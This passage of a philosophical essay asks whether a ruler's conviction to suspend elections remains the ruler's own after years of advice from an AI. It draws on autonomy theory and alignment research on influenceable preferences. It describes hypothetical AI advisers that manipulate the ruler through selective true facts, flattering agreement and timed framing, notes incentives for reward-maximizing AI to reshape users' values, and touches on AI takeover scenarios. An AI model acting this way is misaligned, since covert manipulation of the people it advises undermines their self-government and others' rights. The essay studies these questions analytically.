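# Autonomy and AI influence: when are a ruler's convictions still the ruler's own?

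## The ruler, the adviser and the two questions

Personal autonomy is self-government, which means acting with adequate competence on motives that are in some sense one's own. Philosophers often test their accounts of autonomy on cases of brainwashing and addiction. A ruler who takes advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case because nothing obviously controls the ruler.

Suppose a head of state takes office committed to holding elections. For three years the ruler talks most days with an AI adviser whose output affects the ruler's beliefs and values. By the end of the third year, the ruler is convinced that the country should suspend its elections and signs a decree to do so. The ruler understands the decree, can defend it for an hour without notes, and has no private misgivings. Nobody made any threats, and the adviser has no authority to sign anything.

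Whether that decision is the ruler's own is a separate question from whether the regime is under human control. A ruler might reach a conviction entirely alone and then find that automated ministries carry out something else. Or the ministries might follow every order exactly, while the convictions behind the orders came largely from the adviser. In both cases the ruler has formal control, meaning that a human holds the office and gives the final decision. Effective control is more demanding. It requires that what the regime does depends on a human's aims and would change if those aims changed. Knowing whether the ruler is autonomous is not enough by itself to tell us whether anyone has effective control.

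### Human takeover and AI takeover

The case bears on a dispute among people who study how advanced AI might concentrate power. They commonly distinguish the danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, from that of a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize it. They disagree about how much this distinction matters.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours. Hadshar sees no clean line between human and AI power concentration, since many scenarios will involve some of both, and does not find it obvious that one is much worse than the other. The profile still focuses on the human kind, because Hadshar thinks some dynamics are specific to human actors and finer categories are useful. This is a modest defence of the distinction, based more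 on how to divide up the work than on how the two kinds differ.

Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson describes the likeness in three steps, quoted in a LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration*. First, humanity develops superhuman AI. Second, either that AI is misaligned and seeks power, or a small group controls it. Third, the AI seizes power, for itself or for the group. On this account, the two cases differ only in who benefits. *AI-enabled coups* concludes that many of the same precautions protect against both, such as audits to check that nobody has made an AI secretly loyal to them.

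Yet Davidson also treats the two as separate outcomes and ranks them. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view in its title, partly because people willing to seize the world are likely to be worse than average, and partly because developers train AI systems to be kind and honest far more consistently than evolution or upbringing trains humans. The ranking assumes that each takeover belongs to either a human or an AI, whose values then shape what follows. Two of Davidson's own remarks make that assumption harder to hold. A human in power could follow AI advice, and so handle difficult problems as well as an AI would. And if humans stay in control, their values may shift as they learn more. A ruler could therefore learn from an AI and change values along the way, and it is unclear whether that would count as a human takeover or an AI one.

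In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a different scenario. A head of state pushes for the AI systems in the government and the military to be loyal to the head of state personally, and later cancels the next election. The plan works because the systems will break the law on that person's behalf. The AI carries out a will that already existed, so it seems right to call the result a human power grab. In the opening case, the AI has influenced the ruler's will itself, and human clerks and soldiers could enforce the decree without the AI's help.

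In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats should worry about AI manipulating them, because when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, and courts have always had people who knew how to exploit that paranoia. Harari expects an AI to learn to do the same easily. The history is a good reason to take capture of the ruler seriously, but Harari offers no evidence beyond the analogy with courtiers that an AI would find it easy.

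This kind of influence can also occur without anyone intending it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat the output of AI systems as neutral information may unknowingly adopt the values embedded in it. A ruler could acquire convictions this way.

### Six histories of one conviction

So a good deal depends on how the adviser helped. The following six invented histories show how the same ruler could have arrived at the same decree in different ways.

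- (A) The adviser sets out balanced evidence on countries that suspended elections in a crisis and countries that held them anyway. The ruler checks it, hears from officials who disagree, and concludes that suspension is right.
- (B) The adviser says only true things. It describes the elections that ended in riots and passes over the ones that ended quietly, a selection that moves the ruler towards the conclusion it favours.
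- (C) The ruler grumbles about the last campaign and the adviser agrees. A week later the grumble is a little stronger, and so is the agreement, and in time the leaning hardens. The adviser has no target of its own. Had the ruler leaned towards holding more elections, it would have agreed with that.
- (D) The adviser adjusts framing and timing. It brings up elections on days of bad news, speaks of a "pause", drops the subject when the ruler bristles and returns to it in other words, until the conviction takes hold. The ruler notices none of this.
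- (E) The ruler already leans towards suspension and is afraid of wavering. The ruler asks the adviser outright to make the leaning firmer, knowing what it will do, and the adviser does it.
- (F) The AI has tutored the ruler since childhood. The three years of the opening case become a lifetime, and whatever the ruler once thought about elections came out of the same lessons. No values from before the AI exist to compare with the present ones.

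An adviser "favours" a conclusion if its output tends that way, whatever the cause. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that AI advice might favour the company behind it because the company trained the system to do so, or because no one thought carefully about how the training would skew the advice.

In all six histories the ruler ends with the same conviction and, on reflection, fully approves of it. The histories therefore can't be told apart in the two easiest ways, by looking at the content of the conviction or by asking the ruler, who will sincerely give the same answer every time. Many people will accept A and balk at D. It is harder to explain why in terms that also yield a verdict on the other four. The verdict should also be fair to human advisers. Ministers have always chosen which facts to mention, and courts have always had flatterers, so anyone who condemns the AI in B or C has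 to condemn the minister and the flatterer too.

### What kind of autonomy is in question

"Autonomy" can mean several different things, and the ruler certainly has some of them. John Christman distinguishes the main ones in *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

Christman distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires without external or internal constraints and, on some views, whether they have the means to succeed. Autonomy concerns whether the desires themselves are independent and authentic. Not everyone draws this distinction, since some philosophers use "positive freedom" to mean much the same thing as autonomy. The ruler may well be the freest person in the country, since nobody can stop the decree, but that doesn't settle where the wish to issue it came from.

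Autonomy has two kinds of condition, competence and authenticity. Competence covers capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on be, in some sense, that person's own. The six histories mostly keep the ruler's competence the same and vary whatever makes a conviction authentic. History C may be an exception, because many philosophers count freedom from systematic self-deception as part of competence, and three years of unbroken agreement could make the ruler more prone to self-deception.

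The answer also depends on whether we mean basic or ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible, independent person who can speak for themselves, and Christman holds that any plausible account of it must include most adults. Ideal autonomy means being maximally authentic and free of manipulative or distorting influence, which perhaps nobody achieves. If the ruler only falls short of the ideal, so does every leader who has had a persuasive friend. Denying the ruler basic autonomy is a much more serious charge. On some views, basic autonomy goes together with moral and legal responsibility, so anyone who says the ruler in history D lacks it may have to accept that the ruler is not fully to blame for ending the country's elections.

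A person can also be autonomous in general but not about one particular thing. Christman's example is the addicted smoker, who runs their own life in most respects but, on some views, cannot control this one habit. Similarly, the ruler may be self-governing about taxes, friends and religion while their conviction about elections was produced by someone or something else. A local failure of autonomy might not matter much in a private person, but here it affects the decision that determines whether anyone can remove the ruler.

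Whether the ruler's conviction is their own is a separate question from whether suspending elections is a good idea. On most accounts, a person can be autonomous and still do terrible things, and a ruler could reach a wicked conviction without being manipulated. An adviser could also manipulate a ruler into restoring elections, and it would be just as uncertain whose conviction that was.

### Holding office over oneself

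In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund compare self-government to political government. A political leader can hold office without having any real power to make decisions. In the same way, they argue, a person can have authority over their own motives without having power over them.

The authority in this comparison comes from what it is to act. Only the agent can initiate the agent's actions, so anyone making up their mind has to treat their own judgement as authoritative, even if they judge only that they should obey someone else. A political leader can coherently doubt the legitimacy of their own rule, but nobody can give up authority over their own actions, because nobody can decide what to do while refusing to recognise their own decision. This authority guarantees little, since everyone has it, including people who are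 not governing themselves in any sense worth having. They have the form of self-government, but someone or something else may have the power over what they do.

If the army dictates to a president which laws to approve, an observer can work out who holds power, because the two are separate decision-makers, each with its own point of view and its own power. A single mind has no such separate parties. To say that a person's motives have overpowered them, one must first say what makes a motive external to that person, and philosophers disagree about this. Outside influence alone does not make a motive external, because everyone responds to circumstances they did not choose. An account of autonomy has to distinguish influences that merely shape how people govern themselves from those that make "a mockery of our authority".

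The ruler and the adviser fall awkwardly between the two cases. They are two separate parties, like the president and the army, and one could in principle record everything that passed between them. But by the time the ruler signs, the adviser's contribution has become part of the ruler's outlook, and only one point of view remains. A president under the army's thumb knows it and can resent it. Buss and Westlund remark, in setting out one theory of free will, that a political puppet at least has the option of defiance. In histories B and D the ruler could formally defy the adviser but has no motive to, because the ruler no longer holds any view that would be a reason to object.

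### The families of accounts

The theory behind that remark is incompatibilism, which holds that people do not govern themselves if causes beyond their control fully determine what they do. It is a serious position, but it cannot distinguish between the six histories. If such causes determine the ruler's conviction in all six, the ruler is not self-governing in any of them, including A, and neither is anyone else about anything. The accounts that might tell the histories apart look for something narrower than determination by outside causes.

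On hierarchical accounts, autonomy depends on whether the person's higher-order attitudes, their attitudes towards their own desires, endorse the motive. On historical accounts, it depends on how the motive was formed, and a motive formed in certain wrong ways doesn't count as autonomous. On reasons-responsive accounts, it depends on whether what moves the person would change given good enough reasons. On relational accounts, it depends on how the person stands towards others, either because those relations help to produce autonomy or because they are part of what autonomy is.

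Accounts of autonomy can also be divided, across these categories, into procedural ones, which leave open what an autonomous person may value or how they may live, and substantive ones, which restrict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* counts most accounts of personal autonomy as procedural. Some substantive accounts require the ability to recognise and follow certain moral or political norms. An account of that kind might imply that a ruler who has turned against elections is not autonomous in any of the six histories, even the scrupulous history A, whatever the adviser did.

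## Endorsement: does the ruler stand behind the conviction now?

On a hierarchical account, the conviction belongs to the ruler if the ruler, on reflection, wants it to guide the decision, whatever the adviser did over the previous three years. Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which appears in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers later adopted his theory as a model of autonomy, as Christman observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

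### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as sign a decree or put off signing it. People usually have several at once, and these often conflict. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted. A person's settled intention is not necessarily their will, because they can intend one thing and do another when a rival desire is stronger.

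A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them better. The doctor may have no wish to take the drug, and may even make it impossible to give in. Wanting to have a desire is therefore different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act.

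In Frankfurt's view, second-order volitions make someone a person, and a creature without them is a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may be intelligent and plan at length how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. A ruler who craved power and schemed brilliantly to keep it, without ever forming a view about that craving, would be acting wantonly.

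Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to refrain, and wants that desire to win, but it always loses. This addict can therefore truthfully describe the craving as a force that is not their own. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but does not care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. In Frankfurt's terms, the willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would win whatever the addict thought of it. But the willing addict has made the desire their own, so they still take the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

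The ruler resembles the willing addict. By the end of the third year, the conviction about elections may be so firm that the ruler could not shake it off by trying. On this account, it would still be the ruler's own as long as the ruler wants to act on it. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction somebody else deliberately caused. He concludes that the two may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are each fully responsible for its going on. Likewise, any responsibility the makers of an AI adviser had for the decree would not reduce the ruler's own.

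### The regress, and wholeheartedness

In "Free Agency", a 1975 essay in the same anthology, Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire in the conflict. If merely having a craving doesn't mean the addict stands behind it, it is unclear why merely having a wish to be rid of it should. A person might not care which of their second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care which first-order desire wins. A third-order desire could back the second-order one, but it would need backing too.

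Frankfurt anticipated the worry about a regress of higher-order desires. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Watson replies that stopping there is arbitrary. Andy Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, develops the objection with an addict called Wanda, whose approval of her craving is itself a product of the addiction. Neither Wanda nor an ordinary willing addict has a third-order desire about their approval, so Frankfurt's 1971 account can't explain why Wanda's approval seems hollow and the other addict's does not.

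Frankfurt tried two further answers, which Taylor reconstructs. By 1987 he held that a decision ends the series. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain this with his example of someone who keeps checking a sum, then settles on an answer and decides that more checking would be pointless, so stopping there isn't arbitrary. But people can find that a decision was not really theirs. Taylor cites David Velleman's description of meeting an old friend to clear up a small disagreement and ending up shouting. Only later does he realise that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. "It was my resentment speaking, not I", he concludes. Something similar could happen in history C, where a grumble hardens over many conversations and the ruler may never sit down and decide.

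In the final version of his account, from 1992, Frankfurt no longer relies on a special mental act. A person identifies with a desire when a higher-order desire endorses it and the person is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. Since this is the absence of an attitude, nothing further has to endorse it and the regress never starts. Frankfurt adds that the lack of interest must come from the person's understanding of how things are with them, so someone who has never looked, or who has deliberately contrived not to mind, isn't satisfied in this sense. James Stacey Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that this version fails because it still rests on attitudes the person takes towards their own desires.

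Frankfurt calls the resulting condition wholeheartedness. In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he describes a person who is doing what they want to do, from the desire they want to act on, with no higher-order desire opposing it. He thinks such a person has all the freedom that finite creatures can reasonably hope for. Wholeheartedness doesn't require enthusiasm. People can accept a motive with weary resignation and still make it theirs, and they usually do so without noticing.

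Frankfurt says in these lectures that causes don't matter. He thinks people become responsible for a trait by identifying with it, whether or not they caused it, and he rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. What matters is the present effort to manage oneself, "and not the story of how we came to be" in that position. Outside causes or blind chance could produce a wholehearted person. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt applies the same view to deliberate manipulation. He says that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is morally responsible for what they go on to do with it.

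### Values, plans and the ability to question

Watson's own proposal replaces higher-order desires with values, which he identifies with the ends and principles that a person would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking that this would be at all good. On his view, people act freely when their values are what move them. This helps to stop the regress, because people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others, and so cannot step back from all of them at once.

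It also describes the ruler's deliberation better. A head of state considering a decree asks whether the country should suspend its elections, and may never ask "which of my desires do I want to move me?" Watson thinks practical reasoning is generally like this, and that second-order volitions follow from judgements about what is worth doing.

Watson notes that a strong desire can colour a person's judgement, so that they call its object good only while the desire lasts. In history D, the adviser brings up elections on days of bad news. At first the ruler may have thought it right to suspend them only on those days, and on Watson's view that was not yet one of the ruler's values. It became one when the ruler still believed it on quiet days. Watson also points out that upbringing can leave attitudes that a person's judgement no longer supports. Someone raised to think divorce always wrong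 may be averse to it long after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. So in history F, where an AI has tutored the ruler since childhood, it matters whether the ruler still judges that elections do harm or merely feels uneasy at the thought of them.

As Buss and Westlund explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman holds that a self-governing person's actions must also fit with their more or less long-term plans, which help to make someone more than a succession of mental states. These plans can include general policies, such as a ruler's policy of never counting "it would keep me in office" as a reason for anything. Bratman has also analysed identification as a decision to treat a desire as a reason for acting, an idea that Talbert (2009) takes up in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*.

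Gerald Dworkin first held that autonomous people must identify with their desires. He later required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they identify with their desires, but not that they actually do. He changed his view partly because critics pointed out that people have many authentic traits they don't approve of.

### The six histories

All six rulers pass the endorsement test. In each history the ruler wants the conviction to guide the decision, is satisfied with wanting this, and would, in a calm moment, defend suspension as the right course. Bratman's and Dworkin's versions give the same result if we also suppose that the conviction fits the ruler's plans and that the ruler could ask whether to identify with it. The adviser's scruples in A, selective facts in B and careful timing in D don't change the result. Three years earlier, the ruler would have withheld approval,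 but on these accounts only the ruler's attitude at the time of signing matters.

In history E, the ruler asks the adviser to strengthen the leaning. In his lectures, Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. People who care about a thing want to go on wanting it, and tend to renew the desire if it fades. The ruler in E does this with the adviser's help. But the 1992 version of Frankfurt's account excludes satisfaction that a person has deliberately contrived, and the ruler has asked for a state of mind in which doubts no longer arise. Frankfurt could answer that the ruler already cared about suspension and the adviser only protected an existing commitment. Checking that answer, however, would require finding out what the ruler was like before the request, which is a question about how the present attitude came about.

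On these accounts, a ruler in a different situation might not stand behind the conviction. Suppose the ruler signs the decree while planning to retire after one more term, and has told the party to find a candidate for the next election. The decree doesn't fit those plans, so on Bratman's account it may not be an act of self-government, even if the ruler feels no conflict when signing it. Or suppose the ruler wants to act on the conviction and equally wants to be the kind of leader who would never act on it. Frankfurt held in 1971 that someone with an unresolved conflict like this is in danger of having no second-order volition at all, and in severe cases becomes a bystander to their own motives. Watson similarly suspects that a person split badly enough between two standpoints has no standpoint at all.

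A different ruler could fail Dworkin's revised version if their tutoring had left them unable even to ask whether they stand behind what they were taught. History F doesn't specify this inability, but a lifetime with one teacher could produce it.

None of these failures shows how the adviser behaved. If anything, a ruler is more likely to fail the test after good advice than after skilled manipulation. A ruler who has heard balanced evidence and talked to officials who disagree has good reasons to feel torn, and may sign with a lingering doubt. Clumsy manipulation can also leave a ruler divided, but a skilled manipulator will deal with the doubts and the awkward retirement plans as well as the conviction, so the ruler will endorse it wholeheartedly and pass.

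### When the influence reaches the approval

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christman cites Marilyn Friedman, Irving Thalberg, Robert Noggle and others for the objection that higher-level judgements have no better claim to authenticity than the desires they judge. Manipulation or oppression may taint a person's reflections as much as their everyday choices, and what feels like reflection is often rationalisation. Endorsement is a poor check on the rest of the mind if the same influence has shaped both.

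Watson raised a version of this in the introduction to his anthology. He asked whether the contented citizens of *Brave New World*, conditioned from before birth, might also have effective second-order volitions. He thought brainwashing and indoctrination seem to need a different treatment from compulsive desires, and he admitted in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own account. Appealing to values instead of desires therefore doesn't help, because an adviser that can change what the ruler wants can presumably also change what the ruler thinks is good.

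The objection is strong against B and D. The one-sided history of riots persuades the ruler that elections are dangerous, and it also makes the ruler content to act on that belief. But the adviser in A also influences the ruler's approval, by supplying the evidence that leads to it. The critics therefore need a way to tell bad influence from good that doesn't depend on the approval itself. Some, such as Christman and Alfred Mele, add conditions on how the attitude came about.

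Andy Taylor tries to draw the line using Frankfurt's own theory. He calls some causes "subverting" because the person would no longer identify with the action if they knew everything that had caused it. In his example, a woman on her way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan passes a man slumped in a doorway because somebody has just told her she is running late. She would be shocked to learn that this was why she didn't stop. The ruler in D might be just as shocked to see a log of the adviser's timing, or might shrug and say the conclusion was right anyway. On Frankfurt's view, either reaction matters only once the ruler has it.

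### Owning what one disapproves of

The objection so far has been that approval isn't enough for ownership, but it may not be necessary either. Christman points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean either acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it. People can acknowledge an addiction as part of themselves, so acknowledgement is no sign of autonomy. And people often fall short of their own standards while still governing themselves, so approval seems unnecessary for autonomy.

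Talbert describes someone who neglects an obligation to another person for an enjoyable but trivial pastime. They disapprove of the temptation but give in to it, and they are still to blame. Talbert quotes a later remark of Watson's that a powerful desire usually seduces people rather than overpowering them. Seduction requires some participation from the person seduced, so it may explain what they did but seldom excuses it.

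A ruler might cancel elections out of spite towards an opposition leader and be privately ashamed of the spite. If a motive is the ruler's own only when the ruler approves of it, this spite is not the ruler's own. That seems wrong, and it would give the ruler an easy excuse for cancelling the elections.

Frankfurt replies that his account never required approval in the ordinary sense, only acceptance, which may be grudging. According to Andy Taylor, Watson eventually conceded that people can identify with an action that isn't the one they most value. Both responses are reasonable, but they make the manipulation problem worse. A ruler is easier to bring to resigned acceptance than to full approval, so relaxing the requirement enough for the spiteful ruler to meet it also allows more manipulated rulers to meet it.

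### The case for ignoring history

The best defence of Frankfurt begins with the fact that nobody chooses their starting point. Cyr develops this defence through Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man named Mark receives a neural prosthesis built from the brain records of four thousand dead men. The prosthesis lets him adjust his tastes, and he uses it to fall in love with a particular woman. He worries that the choice wasn't really his, then reflects that everyone has to make a life out of what evolution, parents and chance have given them.

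Cyr argues that if people ever act freely, there must be a first time, and on that occasion they act from a character they had no control over. If freedom required them to have controlled their character beforehand, that earlier control would also have to be free, and so would require still earlier control, without end. No creature with a finite past could do this, so if people are ever free, acting from an unchosen character must be compatible with freedom. Cyr concludes that a kind woman may act freely even after psychologists turn her into a contented killer overnight, a case he adapts from Mele. He doesn't think her ignorance of what happened to her makes a decisive difference, since ordinary people can't trace the exact origins of their values either.

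The argument works well for F. A ruler whose values all come from an AI tutor is much like one whose values all come from a devout father or a military academy, and few people would say the second ruler has no convictions of their own. The argument works less well for B and D. A child has no settled values for an upbringing to displace, but the ruler in those histories took office committed to elections and lost that commitment through somebody else's selection and timing. Cyr shows that people can be free even if they didn't choose their character, but it doesn't follow that every way of replacing a character leaves a person equally free.

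Cyr more or less grants this. He holds that freedom comes in degrees, as a tennis player's control over a serve does, and that manipulation makes people less free because it leaves them with less control over what they are like. On his view, a manipulated person who satisfies Frankfurt's conditions still meets the threshold for freedom. This is sensible, but it gives up part of Frankfurt's claim, since history now affects how free a person is. It suggests that the ruler has basic autonomy in all six histories and is nearer the ideal in A than in D.

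The defence also concerns how we treat people who have changed their minds. Talbert argues that blame for wronging someone depends on how the wrongdoer weighed that person's interests, and that we can judge this without knowing how the wrongdoer came to weigh them that way. A journalist imprisoned for protesting against the decree has a complaint against the ruler, and learning about the adviser's methods need not weaken it. I find Talbert persuasive about blame, but a person could deserve blame for acting on a conviction even if they did not govern themselves in acquiring it.

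Overruling what a person sincerely says they stand for also has a drawback. Political opponents will always be tempted to say that a leader who changed sides was manipulated, and the leader will usually be unable to prove otherwise. A test based only on present commitments protects the sincere convert from that charge, but it protects the ruler in D equally.

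## Approval by the earlier self or the later self

On Frankfurt's account, only the ruler's approval when signing the decree counts. Three years earlier, the ruler would have refused to sign, and it isn't obvious why the later view should take priority, particularly when the adviser helped to produce it.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, have also met this difficulty. Many of their methods treat a person's preferences as fixed and train a system to satisfy them, but preferences change, and the system can help change them. Sometimes a system can satisfy a person more easily by changing what they want than by supplying what they originally wanted.

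### Rewards that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action that helps determine the next state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI's task is to maximize the expected total score. In the ordinary model the reward function never changes. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

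The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan of action would get the person's best score in every cognitive state they could reach.

In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob never wants to see them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each exposure at minus 100. If the AI converts him, he will always want to see them, even if he later stops believing, and he will score each exposure at plus 100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time does best by converting him whenever it has at least three steps, because the gains at the second and third steps outweigh the loss at the first.

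Most people will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. The mathematics describes how the two Bobs disagree but doesn't always show which one to trust.

### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores count. They find that each either allows unwanted influence or requires so much caution that the AI can do very little.

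| Notion of alignment | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self scores that moment | Changing the person often pays |
| Final reward | The last self scores everything | Earlier selves have no say, so almost any influence can qualify |
| Initial reward | The first self scores everything | It can lock the person in, and can still lead to influence |
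| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the person do better than that, and unwanted influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, but the AI may not alter how the person's values develop | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the AI is less capable |
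| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as the correct one | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still lead the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Letting the initial self judge would protect whatever convictions the ruler started with, whether or not they included a belief in elections. If Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist and later drifted away, the best policy by his initial scores would be to draw him back in. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition has to turn him into someone who hates being a poet, and then keep him in that life.

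One reason to let the final self judge is that people often understand an episode better afterwards. But this rule rewards an adviser for making the final self easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chatbots resembles it. People compare finished answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, so a system can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. One would expect such training to produce an adviser roughly like the agreeable one in history C.

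ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is much stricter. The AI may follow a plan only if, judged from every cognitive state the person could reach, the plan's expected total is at least as high as that of the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one to which no other passing plan is at least equal for every state and better for at least one. Doing nothing always passes the first test, and when the selves disagree sharply it may be the only plan that does, as it is in Bob's case.

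In their analysis, Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI already knew every reward function and how its actions would change the person, so better data about people's preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved it.

### Scoring the ruler's change of mind

An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on which version of the ruler is judging. Each version scores two outcomes out of ten: "change", in which the ruler comes to favour suspending elections, and "no change", in which the ruler goes on supporting them.

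| | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruler | 6 | 2 |
| Later ruler | 6 | 9 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 |

The earlier ruler would reject the change, scoring it 2 against 6 for staying the same, while the later ruler would approve it, scoring it 9 against 6. If both must approve, the change fails. It also fails if their scores are added, because staying the same totals 12 and changing totals 11.

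The summed scores favor keeping the ruler's commitment to elections by only one point, and an adviser could easily reverse that result. If the later ruler came to think a little worse of elections and lowered the score for no change from 6 to 4, the change would win by 11 to 10. Adding the scores also assumes that a 9 from the earlier ruler means the same as a 9 from the later one, but a new convert may score more generously.

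The comparison also depends on how many years are counted. Suppose the ruler scores each year as it passes. Three years of unwelcome influence at 2 a year, followed by contented years at 9, give a higher total than a steady 6 once the contented period lasts more than four years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a one-way change between two cognitive states. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximizes the sum of real-time scores has an incentive to cause the change, given a long enough horizon. A ruler who has suspended elections can also expect to stay in office longer, so the change itself adds some of the years that seem to justify it.

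### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose limits on how the systems do so. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. One of their own limits, "reflective endorsement", uses the person's final preferences to measure how dissatisfied they are with the whole course of events. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and an AI's policy is admissible only if dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance.

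Relying on the later self's approval suits many ordinary changes. Someone may resent treatment for an addiction while it lasts and be grateful afterwards, and it would be odd to treat the resentment as decisive.

The influence may have produced the later self who judges it. The ruler in history D looks back on three contented years and wouldn't revise any of them, so the adviser passes the test of reflective endorsement. If the adviser had left the ruler alone, the ruler would still have preferred elections by 6 to 2 at the end of the third year. The test would rule out an adviser whose influence wears off and leaves regret, but not one whose influence lasts, which is more worrying. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period of time instead. That would help if the ruler spent part of the period away from the adviser, but this ruler talks to it most days.

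They also propose four other constraints, some of which do better. "Epistemic integrity" forbids a system from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The adviser in history B would probably break it without lying, since a ruler who hears only about riots will overestimate how common they are. But the constraint covers only factual error, and the adviser in D may have changed how the ruler feels about elections without changing any factual belief.

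"Bounded influence" limits how far a person's preferences can differ from what they would have been under some baseline policy, both at each step and in total. The slow drift in C might stay under the cap at every step and still exceed the cap on the total. But the scrupulous adviser in A may move the ruler exactly as far as the adviser in D does, so a cap on distance would allow both or rule out both.

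"Inner coherence" limits conflict among a person's passing wants, goals, commitments and values, but a skilled manipulator leaves very little such conflict, so a manipulated ruler can still meet this constraint. The last constraint, "empowerment", requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants. Suspending elections would meet this constraint because it keeps the ruler's options open, even though everyone else loses theirs.

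### Holding the ruler to the past

An adviser could guard against a ruler's later judgment being compromised by holding to the ruler's earlier values, but those values may become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has an assistant that estimates its user's values, updates the estimate gradually as the user changes, and pulls the user back towards it. As conditions in society change, so do the values that would serve people best. In the model, the stronger the pull, the longer people keep values that no longer suit their circumstances. They keep using the assistant because they trust one that matches their values, whether or not those values still serve them.

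Tomašev and colleagues observe that such a system gives all its weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. They cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that someone whose values change should decide using a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. In the scoring example, the combined score favours the change when the later ruler gets more than four-sevenths of the weight. The result depends on the weights, so somebody has to justify them.

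They propose weakening the assistant's pull while a user's values lag behind the surrounding conditions. They admit that the model can't distinguish a healthy shift in society from a harmful one, and that stronger anchoring might be protective if, for example, human rights safeguards were eroding. In a country sliding towards one-person rule, their remedy would loosen the ruler's commitment to elections when the country most needed that commitment.

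A record of the ruler's decisions wouldn't show which self to trust either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions in which they chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Although nobody in the study was trying to change their minds, people gave a different answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what they cared about, and their choices alone couldn't show which.

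### When the earlier self is the problem

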